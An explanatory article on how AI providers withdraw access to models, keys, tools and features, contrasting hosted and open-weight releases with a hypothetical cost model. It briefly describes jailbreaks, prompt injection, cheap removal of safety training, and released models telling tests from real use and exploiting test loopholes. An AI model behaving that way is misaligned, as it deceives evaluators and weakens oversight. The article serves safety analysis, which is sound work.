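# Revoking access to AI systems: how accounts, tools, features and public availability are withdrawn when they become unsafe

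## What it means to revoke access to an AI system

Revoking access to an AI system means withdrawing access that a provider has already granted, so that later requests made with it fail. A provider may revoke access because a customer has misused a model, a password or key has leaked, testing has exposed a flaw in a tool, or a government has ordered it to. The provider can stop serving most people who use a capable AI model because they don't have a copy of it and instead send requests over the internet to the provider's servers.

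The term has an older use in computer security. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry *revocation* defines it for digital certificates as permanently ending the link between a certificate and an identity "from a specified time forward". NIST's entry *Invalidate* describes the mechanism, in which the systems that check a credential stop accepting it. Revoking access to an AI system likewise affects only future use, so users keep whatever the model has already produced. It also requires a system that checks each request and can refuse it. Revoking a certificate is permanent, but AI providers often restore what they have withdrawn.

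### What a provider can withdraw

A provider rarely has to choose between full service and none. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists among the possible responses to a security incident revoking API access, freezing fine-tuning, returning to an earlier version of a model and restricting what AI agents may do. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software sends requests to a model.) From narrow to broad, a provider can withdraw:

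- An account. The provider bars one customer, or a list of them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a guide to handling incidents with models already in use, imagine a developer whose systems automatically remove users flagged for prompt injection, the use of crafted text to override a model's instructions.
- A credential, meaning a key or token that proves a user, program or agent may make a request. A company that finds one of its API keys on a public website can revoke that key and issue another, and its account carries on.
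- A route, the path by which users reach a model: the developer's own app, its API, or a cloud company that resells access. On Amazon's cloud platform, a customer who has shared a custom model with other accounts can delete the share, as AWS's *Revoke access to a shared model* explains. The recipients lose that path to the model but keep their accounts.
- A tool, something outside the model that the model can operate. A provider can switch off web browsing and leave users with a model that answers from its training alone.
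- A feature of the service. Fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, is one. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can remove the feature or retract particular fine-tuned models that customers have already made.
- A model version. In April 2025 OpenAI put an updated GPT-4o into service, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use the episode as their example of a reversible release.
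- Public availability. Meta took down Galactica, a language model, after three days because it produced false statements.

The order is only approximate, since removing a popular tool can affect more people than closing a little-used route. A provider can also restrict access without ending it, for instance by capping the number of prompts per hour. A cap slows an abuser down but, unlike revoking the account, still lets the account send prompts. O'Brien and colleagues group all such measures as "deployment corrections".

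### One user's conduct, or a finding about a class

Providers usually ban an account because of something its holder did. Other withdrawals are based on a finding about a whole category of users, a capability, a tool, a feature or a family of models, and they can affect people who have done nothing wrong.

The two cases call for different controls. Suppose one user discovers a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards. Banning that user leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else who learns of it, so the provider needs a control over the capability or the model itself. If the problem is instead a single abuser, and the provider can only shut off the whole model, it would have to cut off every customer to stop that one person.

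To enforce an account ban, the service checks the sender of each request against a list of banned accounts. To enforce a class withdrawal, it checks an attribute of the request or the sender, such as the model, tool or country, against a rule. The rule works only if the service already records that attribute reliably.

On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for any foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines, recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive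 to suspend access* (2026). Because Anthropic could revoke access by model but not by nationality, the withdrawal affected many more people than the order named.

Nationality is not the only information about users that providers lack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are fairly easy to identify and group, while people who reach a model through another company's application are harder. To group those people, the developer needs identity checks and a data-sharing agreement with that company. A developer can also keep an allowlist of approved customers, which might include hospitals or emergency services, whose access continues when everyone else's stops. The developer has to draw up this list before an emergency because vetting customers takes time.

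### Measures that resemble revocation

Refusing a single request does not revoke access. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it put classifiers, programs that screen requests, in front of the model. According to Perez, they diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A user whose question about malware was diverted could still ask Fable 5 about another subject. The distinction is less clear when a provider adds a filter after release that blocks every request of a certain kind. Users then lose a capability they used to have, so the provider has in effect revoked it.

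A developer withholds a model before anyone outside has access to it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Anthropic's earlier decision not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Withholding a model causes far less disruption than withdrawing a released one, because no customer has built anything on it. But the developer must base the decision on pre-release tests, and O'Brien and colleagues expect some dangers to appear only in use, when users find new ways to combine a model with tools or when its developer loosens a limit. By then it is too late to withhold the model.

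Retirement can look identical to revocation from the user's side, since requests to the old model fail in the same way. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list "revoke" and "retire" as separate actions that the host of a model can take. A developer that retires an aging model on a schedule can give its customers months to test a replacement, but one that withdraws a model because it is unsafe cannot, so it needs a fallback ready on the day, such as a weaker model, a reduced service or a human process.

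A pause in training delays the next model but leaves current ones running. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, and later several of the companies' heads, called for a way to slow AI development. Perez observes that these proposals concern the pace of development and leave open how to stop a system already in operation.

The last of these measures, stopping a running process, is the easiest to confuse with revocation. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks of many steps with the help of tools. Along the way it may hand its permissions on to other programs or services, which then act with delegated authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, separate three events that an operator could easily take for one:

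- A cancellation notice shows that a service accepted, or tried to carry out, a request to cancel. Work already under way may continue.
- The exit of a process shows that one program has ended. Tasks that it started elsewhere may not have.
- The revocation of a token shows that the issuer no longer accepts that token. Other credentials derived from it may still work.

In their counterexample, all three happen and the task still goes ahead. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token that started it and sees the local program exit. But the message is already in the queue, and a worker program on another machine picks it up and turns the reservation into a real transaction. Revocation alone can therefore leave earlier work running. Conversely, an operator who kills a program without revoking its credentials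 leaves them valid for the next program that presents them.

### Hosted models and open weights

The discussion so far assumes that requests pass through a point where they can be checked and blocked. Whether they do depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that turn an input into an output. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so every use passes through the provider. If a developer instead releases a model with open weights, anyone can download them, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and copy the model without the developer's involvement.

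A range of arrangements lies between these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through apps, APIs and fine-tuning services, to downloads of the weights and finally full publication of weights, data and code. The first download of the weights is the important step for revocation. Until then, according to Toh and Jain, a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that is downloaded.

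Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Critics cite this irreversibility in their wider case against open weights. Defenders point to the benefits of open weights, including independent research, adaptation to neglected languages and use on private machines where sensitive data stays on site.

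Some control remains after a model is published, but other parties hold it. Hugging Face or the code-hosting site GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A determined one can still look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore relies on distribution platforms, and on companies that build services on the model, for identity checks and monitoring. A developer can also make users sign terms before they download, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes. Ending such an agreement removes the user's permission but does not delete the file from their disk.

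A model can be both hosted and open. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model can ban a customer from its servers, but the customer can then download the same weights and run them at home. A hosted model can also become open against its developer's will. If a thief copies the weights and publishes them, the developer is as powerless to revoke access as if it had released them deliberately.

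### Three questions for every mechanism

A developer that hosts a model can revoke access to it, but a given withdrawal may not work well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) qualifies the ability, saying that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access. Perez's framework assesses any stopping mechanism by what it can stop, where it acts, who can use it, how quickly it works and what collateral harm it causes. For revocation, three measurable questions matter most.

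The speed of a withdrawal is measured by the exposure window, which runs from the start of unsafe access until the last affected use stops. It includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide to act, which can be much longer than the rest. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, which would have worked at once.

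Residual access is the unsafe use that remains after a provider revokes access. It comes from downloaded copies, routes the provider forgot to close, and banned users who return under new names.

Revoking access to an AI system can also stop legitimate use. After the June 2026 withdrawal, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, where companies were looking to such models to find and repair software flaws. A good fallback reduces the loss but seldom removes it, because customers had reasons to choose the stronger model.

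A better answer to one of these questions can mean a worse answer to another, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 10,000 customers use a browsing tool equally often, and 20 of them use it to attack websites. The provider identifies and bans 15 of the attackers. The other five carry on, so residual access is 25 percent, and no honest customer loses anything. If five of the banned attackers open new accounts, residual access rises to 50 percent. Removing the tool for everyone would bring it to zero, provided no other route offers the same tool, but 9,980 customers who had done nothing wrong would lose the tool too. Removal also has a shorter exposure window, because the provider can remove the tool on the day it learns of the attacks, whereas the bans have to wait until investigators have worked out which accounts are responsible.

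## The argument that access nobody can withdraw is irreversible release

Toh and Jain argue for keeping the most capable models behind an interface largely because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one. The irreversibility argument extends this reasoning to hosted models. If a provider cannot in practice end access to a dangerous capability, the public has that capability for as long as the service runs, much as if everyone had downloaded it. Under this argument, a provider should have a working way to withdraw a class of access before opening it to the public.

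### The steps of the argument

The argument's premise is that developers discover some dangers only after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that Anthropic said the same month that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest public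 model, could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. The argument depends heavily on how often released models prove dangerous, and none of these statements gives a figure for that.

The next step in the argument is that withdrawal limits harm. A provider that learns of a danger in the first month and ends access then prevents the harm that later use would have caused. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed GPT-4's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The provider of a hosted model can detect such an attack and revoke the attacker's access, but the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. This step is strongest where harm builds up with use, as with fraud or harassment, and weaker where a single use could do most of the damage, because the provider may act too late.

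The last step of the argument concerns hosted services that could not be withdrawn effectively. A provider may have no record of the attribute that defines the dangerous class, it may not control a company that resells the model, or so many hospitals and businesses may rely on the model that nobody is willing to order a shutdown. In each case, the unsafe use continues after everyone knows about it. Such a release shares the decisive property of published weights, because the developer can learn of a danger and still be unable to end it.

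The argument is that access may be irreversible in practice if the only way to withdraw it has consequences that no provider would accept, even though a provider can always switch off its servers. It is uncertain how often this happens. In June 2026 Anthropic did accept the consequences of withdrawing two models from everyone, though it was under a government order.

A hosted model differs from a published one even when its provider has no working way to withdraw access. The provider still sees the requests, can update the safeguards and may later build the missing control. The two kinds of release can therefore carry different amounts of risk even if they are equally hard to reverse on the day a danger appears.

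### An illustrative calculation

A small model shows how much depends on the withdrawal working. It comes from no published study, and the numbers in it are hypothetical.

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to open a class of access, such as a tool that lets a model browse the web, for T months. Each month of use brings a benefit B. With probability p the class proves unsafe, and then each month of use also brings a harm H. The provider withdraws an unsafe class after t months, but a share q of the use, the residual access, continues. Keeping the class closed has a value of zero. Opening it has the expected value

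V = (1 − p)TB + p[t + q(T − t)](B − H)

The first term covers the case in which the class is safe and people use it for the whole period. The second covers the unsafe case. Its square bracket is the number of months of unsafe use, which is t months at full scale plus a fraction q of the remaining T − t months.

Let p be 0.1, T 24 months, t one month, B 1 and H 20. The first term is then 0.9 × 24 × 1 = 21.6, and each month of unsafe use takes away 0.1 × 19 = 1.9.

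| Residual access (q) | Months of unsafe use, at full scale | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19.7 |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | −2.15 |
| 1 | 24 | −24 |

With these numbers, opening the class is worthwhile only if the withdrawal stops more than about 55 percent of the unsafe use. Delay can do as much damage as incomplete withdrawal. If the withdrawal stops all of the unsafe use but comes after 12 months, the value is −1.2.

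When q is 1, t drops out and the formula becomes V = T(B − pH). The date on which the provider announces a withdrawal makes no difference because nobody stops using the class, so the release is irreversible. The formula gives the same value whether people keep using the class because they downloaded the weights or because a hosted service cannot shut it off.

The shorter formula also shows when the argument's conclusion fails. Irreversible release is still worthwhile whenever B is greater than pH, so a small enough risk or a mild enough harm removes the need for a withdrawal mechanism. Other values of p and H give these results:

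| Chance of proving unsafe (p) | Monthly harm (H) | V if withdrawal works fully (q = 0) | V if release is irreversible (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.7 | −24 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 23.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 21.2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 21.65 | 22.8 |
| 0.6 | 20 | −1.8 | −264 |
| 0.1 | 300 | −8.3 | −696 |

At a 1 percent chance of danger, or a monthly harm of 5, the provider should open the class even if it could never close it again. Being able to close it still adds value, but the decision doesn't depend on it. When the harm is 0.5 a month, less than the benefit, withdrawing the class makes people worse off. In the last two rows, the danger is so likely or so severe that the expected harm from even one month of exposure exceeds the expected benefit of the safe case, so the provider should withhold the class altogether, even if it could close it later.

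The formula spreads harm evenly over the months, although a single attack in the first week could account for most of it. It also treats the people who keep their access as typical users, but someone who opens a new account to get around a withdrawal is more likely than the average customer to be an abuser. If 10 percent of access remains, the people who have it could cause far more than 10 percent of the harm. Nobody knows p or H in advance for a new capability. A provider has a better chance of learning t and q, since it can rehearse a withdrawal and measure how long it takes and what it misses.

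### What a withdrawal cannot recover

Even a withdrawal that stops all later use leaves people with whatever they obtained before it, most obviously the model's outputs. A user who has received working malware, forged documents or instructions for a dangerous procedure keeps them and can pass them on.

An attacker who has used a model to find a vulnerability in a widely used program also keeps that knowledge after losing access to the model. The program stays vulnerable until its maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix. Withdrawing access can delay this process, because defenders who were using the model to look for the same flaw lose it too.

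The third case is a model trained on another model's outputs. A company can send a hosted model a large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique known as distillation. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but the original provider cannot withdraw it because it has never held the weights. If the new model's owner publishes them, part of what the hosted model could do has been irreversibly released.

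The calculation can include these leftovers as a one-off harm, R, that follows if the class proves unsafe, which adds an expected harm of pR. In the base case with full withdrawal, R would have to reach 197 to cancel the value of 19.7, which is nearly ten months of harm at the full rate. Leftovers on that scale are unlikely for a tool that sends phishing messages, because its operator needs the model every day, but they are easy to imagine for a capability where one good answer is enough. Revocation therefore protects much less well against the second kind of danger, and a provider has to rely on refusing the request or withholding the capability.

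### What developers give up when they publish weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the safeguards built into the model, as well as the power to monitor its use and revoke access. In experiments collected by Toh and Jain, one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another broke the safeguards of open models with about a hundred training examples. The developer's tests before release are therefore weak evidence of how safe modified versions are, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

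The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, and Concordia AI, a safety organization that supports openness. It nonetheless advises developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights after further training, and so to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one.

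The argument depends on what skilled users can pass on to ordinary ones. Ordinary users cannot retrain a large model, but once one professional team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, they can download and run that version. Fixes spread less reliably, because the developer of an open model can only publish an update and hope that others adopt it, while the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once.

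Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering. According to the framework, models pretrained on data without hazardous material resist harmful retraining much better than models patched afterwards, and perform as well on unrelated tasks. A user can still supply the missing information, for example through a search tool. Techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model have done worse, and attackers have reversed leading methods by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. If data filtering proves durable, it would lower p and H for open models. That would weaken the case against publishing them, though publication would be no more reversible.

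### Releasing a model in stages

Developers use staged release to try to get the benefits of openness while postponing the step that nobody can undo. They give access to a small group, watch what happens, and then widen access, publishing the weights last. The framework gives Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings because it could help attackers as well as defenders. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

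The framework ties decisions about releasing a model's weights to three zones of risk. In the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions with their safeguards removed, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. New evidence can also move a model into the red zone after publication. The developer cannot reverse the release at that point, so the framework includes only responses by the wider ecosystem.

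The early stages can lower p before the irreversible step. Suppose again that a model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe and a monthly harm of 20, so that publishing it outright has a value of −24. The developer first hosts it for a trial period that would identify 80 percent of unsafe models and raise no false alarms. If the trial finds no problem, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2 percent. Publication is then worthwhile, because pH is 0.43, less than the monthly benefit of 1. A trial that caught just over half of unsafe models would be enough to make publication worthwhile.

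That result depends on two conditions. The developer must be able to revoke access during the trial, or the trial is an irreversible release. The trial must also resemble the release that follows. A trial in which vetted partners use a hosted model with its filters on provides little evidence about how strangers will behave once they have removed the filters.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

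DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company and one of the best-known publishers of open weights, issued a risk policy on December 3, 2026 that addresses this problem. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assesses downloadable weights separately from the services it runs through its website and API. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that it does so because it has less control over how others use a model once its weights are out, and because the weights don't include the protective filters on its servers. DeepSeek therefore turns those filters off when it tests any model it intends to publish.

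The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model). DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones and assigns it a separate level for each danger, so a model can be at the lowest level for manipulation and the highest for cyberattacks.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
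|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, mitigation, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented finding that the remaining risk falls short of the red lines by a sufficient margin |

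DeepSeek must consider a staged release at L2, according to the technology site IT之家. A new ethics committee decides on approval at L2 and L3, with at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams and outside experts invited when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

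All of these measures take effect before the weights are released, which is consistent with the view that little can be done afterwards. However, under the L1 rule, DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest weights anyone has already published, so the threshold for committee approval rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. A model that would have needed that approval one month may need only the standard assessment the next. If several companies used the same rule, each could publish a slightly stronger model than the last without any of them reaching the stricter conditions for long. The framework warns of this pattern, in which small increases in risk add up over releases that each look acceptable.

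Most members of the committee that decides are also DeepSeek staff, and the company has a commercial interest in publishing. 刘 doubts that AI companies will strictly keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with business. Even so, the policy is more specific than a general commitment to caution, since it names the comparison, the test conditions and the people who must approve.

### Whether only added risk counts

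Critics of restrictions on open weights respond that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already make possible. They argue that withdrawing one model prevents nothing if attackers can get the same help from a search engine or another model. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish highly capable open-weight systems, so a user who loses access to a hosted model has alternatives.

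The objection is right that only added harm should count, and this lowers H. If existing tools would cause 90 percent of the harm anyway, the added harm in the base case is 2 a month instead of 20, and irreversible release has a value of 19.2. But if existing tools also supply 90 percent of the benefit, B falls to 0.1 and the value of irreversible release is −2.4. Harm and benefit are then both a tenth of their base-case values, so the decision is the same. To overturn the conclusion, a critic has to show that existing tools are better substitutes for attackers than for everyone else.

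Substitutes also take time to arrive. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If an equal open model appears after 12 months, the hosted model's provider should count only those 12 months. Setting T to 12 in the base case gives a value of 8.9 for full withdrawal and −12 for irreversible release. Revocation then gives defenders at most a year to repair systems.

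Measuring the added risk is difficult because evaluators must agree on what attackers could do without the new model. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. Zhang describes one that did. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with its own closed frontier model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower. Other open models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, scored about as well. OpenAI concluded that publishing the model could add new biological risk, but still published it. The scores can be used to argue for or against publication, because the model was close to both the frontier and what people could already download.

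The objection succeeds for a model much less capable than the best open ones, and a provider loses little by being unable to withdraw such a model. The objection is weakest for a model that can do something no available tool can.

### Research, privacy and independence

Defenders of open weights also argue that the calculation undervalues the benefits of irreversible release. They point to the privacy of running a model on one's own machines and to research on how models work internally, some of which requires direct access to the weights. Security teams can also adapt an open model to their own systems without waiting for a provider. The framework cites Bengio and colleagues, who judge that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing weights.

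Whether the benefits of openness outweigh the loss of the ability to withdraw a model depends on the size of the danger. In the base case, a hosted release with a full withdrawal is worth 19.7. Irreversible publication would match that only if openness raised the monthly benefit from 1 to about 2.8. If the monthly harm is 5 instead of 20, a benefit of about 1.4 is enough. Openness might plausibly add 40 percent to a model's value, and much more for some users, but nearly tripling its value for the public as a whole is much less plausible. Toh and Jain make a similar distinction. They would keep weights open for less capable models, which serve most teaching and much research, and close them only for frontier models.

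Hosted access can replace some of these benefits. For example, a developer can let vetted researchers examine the weights on its own premises, or install a model on a customer's private servers under a contract. But these arrangements can't replace independence, because a user is independent of a provider only if the provider cannot cut them off, which is also what makes a release irreversible. Non-American customers of Anthropic who lost two models in June 2026 because of a US government order had a good reason to want a model that no government could withdraw. Requiring every capable model to be revocable would mean those users couldn't have one.

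### Power over the users

The power to withdraw access can also be abused. A provider could use it to punish a critic or favor a business partner, and a government could use it against another country. Toh and Jain concede that restricting access to frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They propose broad access to the middle tier of models and structured access to the top tier for vetted researchers and auditors, which they say manages the problem without removing it. They would also have public bodies, instead of developers, decide which models belong in which tier. That would shift some discretion from developers to regulators, who could also misuse it.

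The calculation can include part of this danger. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the provider wrongly withdraws a safe class halfway through the 24 months. Users would then lose 12 months of benefit, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 12 = 2.16. The value of the hosted release falls from 19.7 to about 17.5, still far above the −24 of irreversible release. But a monthly benefit of 1 is a poor measure of the harm when a newspaper or an opposition party loses a tool it depends on, or acts cautiously for fear of losing it. Rules on who may order a withdrawal and how users can contest it can reduce the danger, but a society must still decide how much of it to accept in return for being able to stop an unsafe model.

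Without a mechanism for revoking access, the company that runs the servers could still turn everything off, but it would have no milder way to act on a real danger.

### What hosting sites can still do

The remaining objection is that published weights are less permanent than claimed. Takedowns by hosting platforms deter casual users, and the largest models need expensive hardware. According to the framework, the risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors because others cannot easily run or retrain them. A cloud company that rents out such hardware could refuse to run a model that its developer has disowned.

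These limits mean that q for a published model can be below 1. But for a model as risky as the one in the base case, a takedown would have to cut use to less than 45 percent of its earlier level within a month. A takedown stops new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies, and a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would have a great many copies by then. Groups that own powerful hardware are also the least likely to depend on a public website for their copy, so a takedown mostly stops the less dangerous users.

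Toh and Jain make a similar concession about their own proposal, which they expect to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but not to end it. Closed weights can leak, and some developers will publish theirs regardless of what others do. Residual access is therefore a matter of degree for both hosted and published models. If withdrawing a hosted model and taking down a published one both halve use equally quickly, the calculation gives the two releases the same value for the same benefit and harm.

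## How a hosted service withdraws accounts, routes, features and models

A provider that hosts a model can put controls at several points between a user's request and the model's answer. Each control stops some uses and misses others, so the unsafe use that continues after a withdrawal depends largely on which controls the provider has built and where it has put them.

### The five categories of deployment correction

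The literature on designing these controls starts with a 2023 guide by O'Brien and colleagues. They took the procedure from incident response in computer security and many of the controls from an earlier paper on extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues. They sort the controls into five categories.

| Category | Target | Examples | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | A person, organization or group | Blocking an account or internet address; admitting only approved users | The same use by everyone else |
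| Access frequency limits | The volume of use | Caps on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, on end users or on applications | Every kind of use, at a lower volume |
| Capability or feature restrictions | What the model can do | Shorter context windows, session resets, no fine-tuning, output filters, limits on autonomy | Harmful use that doesn't need the missing capability |
| Use-case restrictions | The purpose of the use | A ban on high-stakes applications, a narrower model, fewer tools | Banned uses that the provider doesn't recognize |
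| Shutdown | The model as a whole | Removal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the system, a moratorium | Use of copies outside the provider's control |

A provider can shorten a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The model then loses track of long tasks, which hampers an agent running a long cyberattack more than a person asking short questions. A provider can also try to train a dangerous capability out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the capability, so a new jailbreak may still elicit those answers.

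The categories also differ in what a provider has to know. A provider only has to count requests to cap volume, but to ban a use it has to work out what a request is for, and a request to summarize a medical record looks much the same whether a student or a hospital sends it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that a ban on high-stakes applications requires identity checks on customers.

Shutdown ranges from steps a provider can reverse in minutes to steps it can't reverse at all. A provider can put a model back on the market after withdrawing it, but decommissioning may involve deleting the model's data or physically destroying the equipment. A moratorium keeps a model offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

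Providers can combine these measures. For example, a provider might let outside auditors fine-tune a model while other customers use it without that feature, or limit the model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications.

### The path of one request

Suppose a software company's program asks a hosted model to search the web for reports of a security flaw and summarize them. The request passes through an identity check, a credential check, a policy gateway, model routing, tools and an output filter. Real services may combine or reorder these stages.

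A provider usually checks a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, using anything from an email address to a passport. Closing the account stops every program that depends on it, but it doesn't stop the same person from opening another, and it may not reach the people who use the model through that customer's application. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 controls on AI services using the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. It rates account identity and request tracing as adequate against users with few resources, partly effective against more capable users and inadequate against those with the resources of a state. The identity check also works only for facts that the provider has recorded, as Anthropic's difficulty with nationality showed.

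**Credential check.** The program sends a key with its request, and the service checks whether the key is valid. Vendors can issue separate keys for separate projects, so revoking one key can stop a single program without interrupting the customer's other work. The customer's other keys still work after the revocation. Revoking a key also doesn't stop jobs that check it only when they start, like the agent's queued reservation that Zhu and Wang describe.

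The **policy gateway** compares each request with rules about who may use which model, tool or feature. A provider can enforce a class withdrawal at the gateway by changing one rule. Providers often do this with a feature flag, a setting that the running service reads to decide whether a feature is on. Staff can change a flag without releasing new software, but the change has no effect on a server that still holds the old value or on code that never reads the flag.

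Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway for agents that use an application's tools. It refuses every request that its rules don't explicitly allow. When an operator revokes a key, the revocation must take effect immediately at every address where the service accepts requests. The gateway also works out the list of available tools from the agent's current permissions:

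VisibleTools(a) = {t : ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t)}

The server lists tool *t* for application *a* only if *a* holds every permission *t* requires and no other policy forbids it. If an operator removes the permission to delete transactions, the deletion tool disappears from the list. An agent that already has the tool's name can still request it, but the server rejects the request.

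Approvals can also go out of date, because a person may approve an action hours before it runs and the record it affects may change in the meantime. An optional part of the protocol has the server check the record again just before acting and refuse if it has changed.

All of this assumes that outsiders can reach the application only through the gateway. An old address that bypasses the gateway would remain open after a withdrawal. Zhu and colleagues also exclude a malicious administrator, who could restore the permission.

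**Model routing** determines which model version and server answer a request. A provider can change the routing to withdraw a version from everyone at once or send its traffic to an earlier version. The change can miss fine-tuned versions that the service lists separately and requests already in a queue. OpenAI, for example, offers a batch service with a 24-hour completion window. If a service like that checks permission only when a customer submits a batch, it could run a model hours after its withdrawal.

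**Tools.** The model in the example requests a web search, and what the provider can stop depends on who runs the search. According to Ansari, OpenAI runs some tools, including a code interpreter, on its own infrastructure and can switch them off directly. With Anthropic's tools for running commands and editing files, the model only writes an instruction, and the customer's software carries it out. Anthropic can withdraw its definition of such a tool, but Ansari finds that Anthropic doesn't control access tool by tool, and customers can define their own tools. A customer who loses a provider's search tool could therefore connect the model to another search engine.

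The last control is the **output filter**, which checks the answer before the user receives it. A provider can add a rule that blocks a whole category of answers, such as working malware. The filter misses answers in a form it doesn't recognize, and it can't reverse anything the model's tools have already done. A provider can tighten a filter for everyone only if customers can't change or skip it, and sometimes they can. Anthropic filters answers on its own servers, while the OpenAI filter in Ansari's comparison is a free service that customers call separately. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four categories of harm but keeps its filter for child sexual abuse material fixed.

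### Fallback models and approved users

If a provider withdraws a model without replacing it, its customers' applications may stop working. The simplest fallback is to route their requests automatically to an older or weaker model. This keeps the applications running, but their results may get worse without anyone noticing, because customers tested the applications with the stronger model. The alternative is to return an error and let each customer choose a replacement. Zhu and colleagues require their gateway to give a standard reason for each refusal, so that a program can tell a revoked permission from a temporary fault and doesn't keep retrying.

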